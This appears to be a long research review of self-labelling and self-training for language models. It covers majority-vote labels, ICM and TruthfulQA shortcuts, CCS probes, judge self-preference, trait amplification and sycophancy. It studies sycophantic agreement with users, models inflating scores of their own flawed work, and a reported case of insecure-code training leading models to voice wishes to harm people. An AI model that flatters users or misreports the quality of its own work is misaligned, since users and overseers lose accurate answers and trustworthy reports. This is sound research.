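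Of the rows in the table, the reward model is the closest to preference judgements. Its errors were the most strongly aligned, yet its update pointed almost exactly in the right direction. Shared errors evidently do little damage when they are small relative to the correct signal. That signal may be unusually strong on maths problems, where a reward model can easily distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

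### Where the cancelling stops

All these measurements come from maths, and most describe a single update. Training runs are harder to predict. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with gold labels and once with votes. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the accuracy of single attempts on MATH-500 by about 24 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26 points from gold labels. But the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes, compared with 84.5 per cent with gold labels.

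So the vote-trained model mostly got better at giving its majority answer on the first try. It improved much less at correcting wrong majorities, which is what fixing misconceptions would require. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, 13 of the 66 that started with a wrong majority had a correct one after 20 steps, while 3 of the 68 that started with a correct majority ended with a wrong one. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. This may also be how the models that He and colleagues describe came to beat their own original majority vote.

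Doubling the batch did not close the gap with gold labels, and the cause is still unclear. One clue is that errors from successive steps were not quite independent, because their sum over nine steps grew slightly faster than a random walk would. The runs lasted only 26 steps, which is too short to show whether the late collapse that other researchers found would occur.

The labels must also come from the current model. When Wilson and colleagues used votes from the original model, the labels were nearly as accurate but produced only 63 per cent of the gold update, compared with 98 per cent for the current model's votes. Shafayat and colleagues still got good results from stored votes. The two findings are compatible if older votes mainly make the update smaller, because a longer run can make up for that.

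Repetition is a bigger problem for the cancelling argument. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on up to 64 multiple-choice questions together, with shared parameters, and repeated them many times. Each question still locked into one answer, often a wrong one when the question was hard. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small maths model trained on competition problems learned to solve some that its initial majority vote had got wrong, possibly because related problems shared a method. The model also lost some answers that the initial vote had got right, which the researchers put down to repeated rewards for wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues accept this limit and recommend fresh, varied questions.

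The argument may also be weaker for facts than for maths. A model that learns to factorise on one problem can use the skill on the next, but the date of an obscure treaty has no such connection to the other questions in a batch. If the model has the date wrong, those questions may outweigh the wrong label, but they cannot supply the right date. The mistake most likely persists without doing harm elsewhere, which is still entrenchment, though of the mildest sort. This outcome reconciles much of what Wilson and colleagues expect for such a question with what Africa and Mani expect. Nobody seems to have measured whether a factual question's own gradient counts for more than the 1 per cent found in maths.

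### Whether misconceptions share a direction

Wilson and colleagues expect self-made labels to fail where many people hold the same false beliefs, but they did not test this. The obvious experiment would be to compute their corrected cosine on a few hundred misconception questions. No one has published such a result yet.

The prediction requires more than a set of popular errors. The beliefs that people use ten per cent of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from space have no obvious connection, so a model could learn each as an isolated mistake. The errors would add up only if something biased the model's answers to both questions in the same direction.

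Either of two habits would make unrelated misconceptions behave as one shared error. The model may tend to give the answer that people most often give. In the maths experiments, rewarding the answer of one randomly chosen solution favoured common answers on every question, but lowered the corrected cosine only to 0.96. The cosine could fall further on questions chosen because the common answer is false. The model may also tend to accept whatever a question presupposes. For example, "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" suggests that something notable happens, when the true answer is that nothing much does.

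In the closest thing to a direct test, Canavan and colleagues applied several label-free methods to Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether statements were factually correct. The statements came from LIAR, a dataset drawn from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political stance better than factual correctness. The exceptions combined many probes of the model's internal activity.

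This is a shared error that would not cancel out, because the labels followed politics on statement after statement. The labels were presumably also quite coherent with each other. But the experiment is limited evidence about misconceptions. The methods used prompts and probes, and none of them trained the model on its own labels. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many politicians' statements are true, in which case the methods had little knowledge to find.

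### ICM's score on TruthfulQA

The best evidence on the other side is that a self-labelling method passed a test of misconceptions. *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write.

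Wen and colleagues turned the answers into claims for a model to judge true or false. Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9 per cent after training on ICM labels and 92.0 per cent after training on gold labels. The base model scored about 60 per cent without examples or training. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, training on ICM labels gave a moderately lower score than training on gold labels.

At face value, this is a serious problem for the entrenchment view, because a model that had read these misconceptions many times labelled most of them false once it had to label all the claims coherently. The result is plausible, since the web also contains many articles that debunk popular beliefs, and a large model could learn both the belief and the correction. The smaller model's weaker result fits this explanation. Judging claims is easier than answering questions without repeating a falsehood, but the test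 is still relevant because a preference labeller also has to judge.

Still, the score is less impressive than it looks, mainly because ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA came from the answer key. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that part of ICM's performance might come from that leak. Wen and colleagues' results also suggest this, since ICM's labels beat GPT-4o's by 9 points on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o's labels gave 81.9 per cent, but by only 2 to 3 points on the other three main tasks. The leak can't explain everything, though, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule.

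An answer's wording also helps predict whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length, its hedging and its number of negations. The classifier had no access to the question or to the answer's meaning, yet it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the signal came from negation. According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25 per cent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of false ones.

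Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. It also supports the idea that misconceptions share a direction, at least in this benchmark, since false answers tend to agree with what the question suggests and true ones tend to contradict it.

ICM could plausibly settle on a rule such as "denials are true", because it makes labels easy to predict from one another. *Judging by the Cover* tested what happens when a classifier does learn such cues. The study used 131 misconception questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer had the denial or hedging and the true answer was a plain assertion. The questions were written by a language model, then checked by a second model and by hand. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA's gold labels got only 26.7 per cent of them right,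 far worse than guessing. The same kind of classifier got 45.0 per cent after training on a set of questions with the most revealing pairs removed.

A model trained on this benchmark's gold labels can therefore learn something other than truthfulness, and the ordinary test set would not reveal it. This makes matching gold labels to within about a point weaker evidence of truthfulness than it seems. Nobody has reported how a model trained on ICM's labels does on the reversed questions.

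The six features cannot account for a score of 91 per cent, but stronger shortcuts exist. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between the true and the false answer without showing it the question. It was right 83 per cent of the time. Some of this accuracy surely reflects real knowledge, because a reader can reject "The Great Wall is visible from space" without knowing the question. Chandak and colleagues stress that a model that can take a shortcut does not necessarily take it when it sees the question.

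These last tests used a version of the benchmark with two answers per question. The TruthfulQA team introduced it after critics found that the older multiple-choice format, which has several false answers, rewards tricks such as picking the odd one out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that these tricks become possible when a model sees all the options together. Wen and colleagues asked about one claim at a time, which should make the tricks harder to use. However, ICM shows the model many other labelled claims in the same prompt, and these may include other answers to the same question.

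Llama may also have seen the benchmark during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not check this, but they argue that memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, since the untrained model did little better than guessing and they had changed the format of the questions. The first argument is not strong, because their case for elicitation is that a model can know more than its unprompted answers show, and that could include memorised answers.

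Even with cleaned data, a benchmark can only include misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, and well-known corrections are all over the web. A false belief that most web pages repeat and very few contradict would be a much harder test of whether coherence recovers the truth. It would also be hard to put in a benchmark, because the people who write the answer key might believe it themselves.

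### How often models repeat the same false answer

Misconceptions are only one possible source of stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors on trivia and school-science questions. For each question, they took a model's most likely answer and 15 random samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

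Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. Their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent as in small models or became slightly more so. The mistakes that remain in a large model are therefore more likely to be ones it repeats every time, and a majority vote would reward every one of those repetitions. (The samples used fairly little randomness, which makes repetition more likely.)

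Developers cannot easily filter these errors out. Tan and colleagues tested a method that flags a question when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Its score was how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity did better, but they were also less accurate on self-consistent errors.

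The researchers don't know what causes these errors, but they name misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause. Their figures suggest that it is not the main one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap should be larger if both models had learned the same popular beliefs from the web. Most stable errors may therefore be more like a wrong treaty date than the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and if so they could be scattered enough to cancel out in a batch.

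Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which affects how many errors they make and how alike those errors are. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives six wrong answers, four identical and two unique, the chance is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 40 per cent.

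| Questions | Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 38% | 51% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 30% | 49% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 8B | 65% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 32B | 61% | 74% |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, across five sets of questions and two model sizes. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at questions the model got wrong at least twice both with reasoning on and with it off. With reasoning off, the larger model's wrong answers were a little more varied on every set of questions. With reasoning on, size made no consistent difference.

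More agreement among wrong answers should make self-training riskier, because a wrong majority forms more easily. But reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37 to 14 per cent. A reasoning model that trained on its own votes would start with fewer wrong majorities, but they would be harder to overturn.

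Much less is known about whether these answers stay the same when a question is reworded, since both studies sampled repeatedly from a single version of each question. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding that is unconnected with the theory of collapse. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the GPQA-Diamond questions on which more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed, although the exact model versions were not recorded. When Ding reordered the answer options, the accuracy of majority answers fell from 50 to 29 per cent. Part of the agreement had depended on an option's position in the list, for both right and wrong answers. A false answer that depends on this order can stay the same across repeated samples but change when the options are reordered, so training a model to agree with itself across different orders could at least expose the error.

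## Persona quirks and what self-made preference labels come to measure

A model judge that gives the same verdict regardless of the order of the replies or the wording of the prompt is following some rule, but the rule may have little to do with quality. The judge can sort thousands of replies by length, cheerfulness or political leaning without contradicting itself. In practice, methods that label without human answers tend to pick out a salient feature, a property of the examples that the model represents strongly. This may be the property the developer asked about or something else, such as one of the model's own quirks.

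### Consistency alone fits any rule

The problem is easiest to see in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the older method that scored well below ICM on school maths and Alpaca. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it to find out what a model knows even when its written answers are wrong. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the model's internal activity for both versions and subtracted the average for all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that the last word would not give the difference away. A small probe then turned the activity into two probabilities of being true, *p*₊ for the "Yes" version and *p*₋ for the "No" version. Training the probe minimises

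[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything. The formula uses no gold labels.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth meets these conditions and that few other features would. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on gold labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy stayed above 80. CCS does not identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so for the evaluation they took whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

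Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the conditions are far less selective than Burns and colleagues had hoped. Any rule *h* that gives each question a 1 or a 0 can get a perfect score, even one that gives a 1 to questions with an even number of letters. If the probe outputs *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*, the first term is (*h* − *h*)², which is zero, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

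Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Wherever such a probe disagrees with a chosen rule, subtracting both of its probabilities from 1 reverses its answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. If the second term of the loss is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike, the total loss does not change, whatever rule is chosen.

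The theorems show that such probes exist, but training may never find them, and a model's activations probably don't encode how many letters a question has. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on which features are most prominent, and they see no theoretical reason to expect knowledge to be the most prominent one.

The rule that replies A and B cannot each be better than the other has the same weakness, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings of a thousand pairs obey it. ICM's other criterion, mutual predictability, eliminates nearly all of them. For example, a base model could hardly predict one label from the others if the labels depended on letter counts. But the criterion still keeps labellings that follow a rule the model can learn from examples, such as one person's consistent opinion.

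### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The CCS probe was meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and it normally did this well. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

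Real data rarely contains anything so crude, so the researchers next wrote prompts that introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt gave Alice's opinion of the review, which the researchers chose at random. The probes predicted her opinion accurately but mostly failed to predict whether the review was positive.

In a third test, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The prompt only showed her classifying other texts by topic. She was correct except on texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then made the same mistake on company texts but did well on the rest. Two simpler methods for grouping the activity kept most of their accuracy.

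The evidence from the Alice example is a little weaker than it sounds. The second prompt practically tells the model to go along with her, and she had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was as clear in a model trained to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probe may not represent Alice's opinion. It could be detecting whether the word "positive" appears twice, but either way it fails to label the review itself.

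Farquhar and colleagues also have a broader worry, that better consistency tests may not help. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so somebody could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts web text benefits from representing what different political groups, superstitious people or famous individuals believe, and each set of beliefs is fairly consistent. Their worry is a conjecture about future methods, and ICM, which came later, does use more structure than CCS.

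### A taste the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues tried the opposite case, a preference the model had no reason to hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and the researchers labeled that poem as better. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

This is somewhat reassuring about quirks that a model does not already have. A search for coherent labels brings out ideas that the base model associates with the task, and it does not particularly associate good poems with the sun. For the same reason, self-labelling cannot teach a model a developer's house style or any other arbitrary preference, even a harmless one, so someone has to supply such preferences.

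The test gives no reassurance about quirks a model already has. The score only measured agreement with the sun rule, so ICM's labels may have been quite coherent by some other standard of good poetry. If Llama had liked poems about the sun, the same search would presumably have found that preference and scored well, and a developer who wanted good poems would have had consistent labels favoring poems about the sun.

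### When the strongest feature is the wrong one

Canavan and colleagues made the distracting features more realistic and tested more methods, including bootstrapped few-shot labelling, a lower-compute substitute for ICM. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. The prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within five points of their normal accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and within two points when they changed its tense.

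The order makes sense if the methods follow whatever the model represents most strongly, since somebody's agreement is more informative than an exclamation mark in most writing. But this explanation was made after the fact, because Canavan and colleagues inferred how salient each feature was from the damage it did and did not measure salience separately.

The instruction in the prompt had surprisingly little influence on the labels. The methods that sorted the PolitiFact statements by political stance when asked about factual correctness also did so when asked about stance. Similarly, when asked which news-site comments were sexually explicit, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched sexual explicitness. A developer who checked only the stance and toxicity prompts would conclude that the methods do what the prompt asks.

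A third experiment, on Llama 3.1 70B, mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low, and political claims in between. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total spread in scores that came from the maths. That share would be close to 100 per cent for a method that gave political claims middling scores, and about half for one whose scores were as extreme on politics as on maths. No method without gold labels for the task reached 60 per cent, though some ranked a correct solution above a wrong one more than 80 per cent of the time.

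Mixing arithmetic problems with political slogans is artificial, and some methods apparently just learned to distinguish the two sources. But preference labelling has a milder form of the same problem. Whether a reply should be blunt or gentle is partly a question of values. If a labeller is as confident about that as about arithmetic, a confidence threshold will not flag the pairs on which people reasonably disagree.

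*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs of internal activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which should remove a feature such as "Banana" before it reaches the probe. Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their data, and it did not change their conclusions. Combining many probes, or adding gold labels from an easier task, helped in some cases but not reliably.

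### Whether model judges favour their own replies

In all these tests, the distracting feature was in the text. A model's own habits could also distract it, and of these, researchers have measured self-preference the most. The simplest measure, how often a judge picks its own reply, is misleading because a strong model's reply may be the better one.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only replies of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored replies from twenty other models on a ten-point scale, and two replies counted as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the twenty models judged its own replies against equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own reply both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given reply both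 times when neither was its own.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own reply in 74 per cent of comparisons, against a baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19 per cent, against a baseline of 42 per cent, so it favoured other models' replies. Of the twenty judges, eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it, and three were close to neutral. Skill at telling strong replies from weak ones did not protect a judge from bias.

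Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to cancel general preferences, such as one for long replies, but it probably does not do so fully. It averages over replies by many other models, so a judge that prefers long replies and also writes them will still score above it.

Difficult questions can also make a judge seem to favour its own answers. A judge that got a question wrong may not recognise the right answer, and so will vote for wrong answers whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control for this. Whenever a judge had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge still voted for the wrong answer. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods had found.

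The remainder varied across models and tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62 per cent, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it gave its own inferior summaries about 20 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference without differences in writing style. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had selected from a common pool. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared and they slightly favored other models' selections. When selections were labeled, the judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another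 model's, whether or not the labels were true.

These results are mildly reassuring for self-training. Developers can leave off the author's name, and in many self-training loops the same model writes both replies, so a bias towards the author cannot favour either one. But style can still affect which reply is chosen. If a model usually writes one way and also scores that style highly, its most typical reply will tend to win.

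### How selection inflates a model's opinion of its work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how this kind of bias grows when a model revises its own work. In self-refinement, which involves no training, a model criticises its answer, rewrites it, and keeps the new version only if it scores that version higher than the old one. They had models translate from Yoruba into English and score the translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. They defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score.

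Over ten rounds, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-3.5's bias started at 19.6, so it had less room to grow, and reached 21.9. These figures come from one graduate student's assessment of 50 translations from each model at the start and 50 at the end, but an automatic quality measure gave similar results.

One sentence to be translated was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. After two revisions, the translation still described the rats as both non-diabetic and diabetic, and a human still scored it −11, but GPT-4 had raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0. The revisions had mostly changed the phrasing. Across the dataset, the translations became more fluent but not more accurate.

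In self-rewarding training, a model writes several replies to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the ones it scores highest. Xu and colleagues studied translations selected in a similar way. They used an automatic estimate of true quality to measure the bias in the selected translations before any training on them.

| Replies to choose from | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
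| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Part of this growth would happen even with an unbiased judge. Suppose 32 replies are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The top score will be about two points too high, because picking the highest score favors replies with large positive errors. These random errors don't consistently favor any kind of reply, so they would do little harm to later training. A shared taste is more worrying, and Xu and colleagues found some evidence of one. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to rephrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. Quality fell, and all three models overrated the rephrased versions more than the originals.

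A simple formula shows what training would do with such a taste. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. In the standard trade-off used for the majority vote, each idealised update multiplies a reply's probability *p* by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward. Putting in *r* = log *p* gives

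*p*′ ∝ *p*^(1 + 1/β).

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model can give only two replies, a playful one with a probability of 60 per cent and a plain one with 40, the playful reply's probability rises to 69, then 84, then 96 per cent. This improves the model if its most likely replies are also its best, which is often true of maths solutions. There is less reason to expect this of jokes and metaphors.

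### What repeated training does to a trait

In most real training runs, traits did not grow as the formula predicts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models a trait, then trained each generation on the output of the one before. Their seven traits included superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and a mystical, effusive manner they call "bliss". Another model rated the trait's strength in each generation from 1 to 100.

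When each generation learned to imitate the previous one's replies, starting afresh from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. With enough examples, bliss lasted for twenty generations without growing. The exceptions were hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew sharply when the first model learned from 24 examples of it, but nearly vanished when the first model learned from 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run used the same first model with new random seeds, and none reproduced the growth. When the training material was standalone documents instead of chat replies, 12 of 270 runs showed growth of at least 15 points. Models that amplified a trait in these set-ups usually became incoherent as well, and one eventually answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

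Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The latest model wrote the chosen replies and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When each round continued from the previous round's model, superstition and bliss grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The replies mostly stayed coherent, although the sentences became very short. The growth largely disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

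The effects accumulated here because every round rewarded whatever set the new model apart from the original, which pushed the model in the same direction each time. Imitation, by contrast, copies a target and loses a little each time.

The researchers decided in advance that newer replies would win, to represent users who gradually come to prefer whatever the latest model does, so these runs do not show that a model's own verdicts would produce that push. A model that judged the pairs itself might produce the same push if it resembled LongCat, or the opposite if it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiments suggest that a preference in the labels matters more when a developer keeps training the same model than when each version starts afresh. A quirk that survives twenty generations without growing is still entrenched in the broad sense.

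Bliss closely resembles the manner that took over Claude 3.5 Haiku's science answers. Plain imitation rarely amplified it in the models that Roe and colleagues trained, but repeated revision for coherence apparently amplified it in Haiku without changing the model's parameters.

### Quirks with other causes

Self-labelling is only one way a quirk can grow, and it is rarely the main one in the cases developers have explained. The goblins, for instance, began with a reward for playfulness. Length and formatting habits can come from a separate reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples in which training on an ordinary reward model's outputs, with no self-labelling, made Gemma 2 and Llama 3 write longer replies with more bold type and more paragraphs.

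Users can also be the source of a bias. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated models that retrain on their own output while user feedback affects which data they receive. One of their two measures of bias rose and the other fell, so this closed loop does not strengthen every bias at once.

Other quirks seem to come from the original training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes some cases from Anthropic's models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Claude models also express distress and joy, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in the later training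 that would directly encourage this. They think the models picked it up from the people whose writing they learned to imitate.

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. Self-labelling consists largely of true-or-false questions, so a bias like this would affect many labels. ICM's reversed claims should catch it in preference pairs, since a model that rejects both "A is better" and "B is better" has contradicted itself, but they would not catch a preference for exclamation marks.

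A model can pass on quirks through data that seems unrelated to them. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes expressed a preference for cats too, and one reply began with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, in other experiments, in small Qwen and Gemma models.

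If this happened easily, removing every goblin from a model's output before reusing it would not be enough. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, which makes the results on its models hard to interpret. The cat experiment also passed the trait on through generated text, whereas a preference label carries only one bit. A large set of labels could still pass on a taste in the ordinary way, by favouring replies that show it.

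### The base model and the assistant as labellers

Wen and colleagues used base models to make the labels, whereas a self-rewarding loop normally uses a model already trained as an assistant. Whether the two would pass on the same quirks depends on what that additional training changes.

Marks and colleagues argue that a base model learns to continue text in the voice of many characters, which they call personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. They think this explains much of how assistants behave, but they are unsure how complete the explanation is.

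ICM's prompts end with the words "I think this Claim is", and to a base model that "I" could be nearly anyone. The other labelled examples are its evidence about who is speaking. Searching for labels that predict one another would then amount to searching for answers that a single character might plausibly give. That character could be a careful expert, a flatterer or Alice. Farquhar and colleagues found a hint of this when they applied the unsupervised probes to TruthfulQA. Accuracy improved when the prompt introduced a Professor Smith who avoids common myths. It also improved when they kept his instructions and left out the professor, so the character may not have been what mattered.

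A finished assistant has a more settled character than a base model, and its judgments will reflect that character. If its training rewarded playfulness, it may well score playful replies highly. A base model has not had that training, so it is less likely to bring such quirks into its labels. It can still pick some up, because recent training text contains a lot of writing by earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues suggest that new models may copy the emotional manner of previous assistants from this text, and a quirk such as a liking for goblins could spread the same way.

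The two labellers may also differ less than their manner suggests. Marks and colleagues cite research showing that assistants largely reuse the internal features of their base models. One study found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from others, and this direction existed before the model was trained as an assistant. The assistant's preferences would then depend on which existing features it relies on most.

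The best test would be to have a base model and the assistant trained from it label the same pairs, then check whether their disagreements lean one way, for instance towards warmer replies. The closest comparison comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that commercial chat models, asked for verdicts without examples, did considerably worse than ICM on all three of their main benchmarks. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labeller from the effect of ICM's search, and because it measures accuracy, it cannot show whose preferences the errors reflect.

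The persona account also predicts that a bad label can affect more than the habit it rewards. Marks and colleagues expect training on a reply to make the assistant more like the sort of character who would write it. They point to experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the prompt had explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because the model was then just following instructions. If the labels in the sudoku example favour the reply with the missing attachment because it is short and cheerful, the model might learn to be brief or to bluff.

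## Sycophancy and when consistency training reduces or amplifies it

A sycophantic model gives conflicting answers to the same question because it consistently agrees with the user. If one user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 and another suggests 7, the model agrees with both. Training that compares its answers with and without a user's opinion should therefore reduce sycophancy, while training that rewards it for treating every user the same way could increase it, and researchers have found both outcomes.

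### Teaching a model to ignore the user's hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method that makes the first kind of comparison. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works in three steps:

1. The model reasons through a neutral multiple-choice question and answers it.
2. The developer adds a line in which the user suggests one of the options, picked at random.
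3. Training makes the model more likely to give its original reasoning and answer to this leading version.

The user's suggestion is sometimes correct, so the model can't just learn to reject every suggestion. Nobody checks whether the original answer was right.

The researchers applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10,000 training examples, plus 10,000 ordinary requests that the model had answered itself, to protect its general skills. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pushed it that way. As a control, they trained the same model on its own answers to neutral questions. The figures are in percentage points, except those for "Are you sure?" and reply order, which are the percentage of cases in which the model changed its answer.

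| Source of pressure | Before training | Plain self-training | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two replies to compare appear in the opposite order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average over the eight pressures not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) nearly removed the bias it targeted and reduced most of the others. The control, plain self-training, also reduced the effect of a suggested answer by about a quarter, so it did not entrench sycophancy in this model.

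BCT barely reduced the bias from reply order, the only test in which the model had to say which of two replies was better. Chua and colleagues point out that BCT needs a neutral version of the prompt, but two replies always appear in some order. BCT also did not make the model's answers more stable when the researchers reworded a question.

Some of the biased reasoning was quite coherent. In one case, GPT-3.5 argued that a falling stock of capital goods helps economic growth because it can mean businesses are investing in newer technology. On a set of exam questions, the share of all responses with biased but internally consistent reasoning fell from 27.2 to 15.1 per cent. Reading the arguments alone would not have exposed many of these mistakes, but comparing them with the model's neutral answers did.

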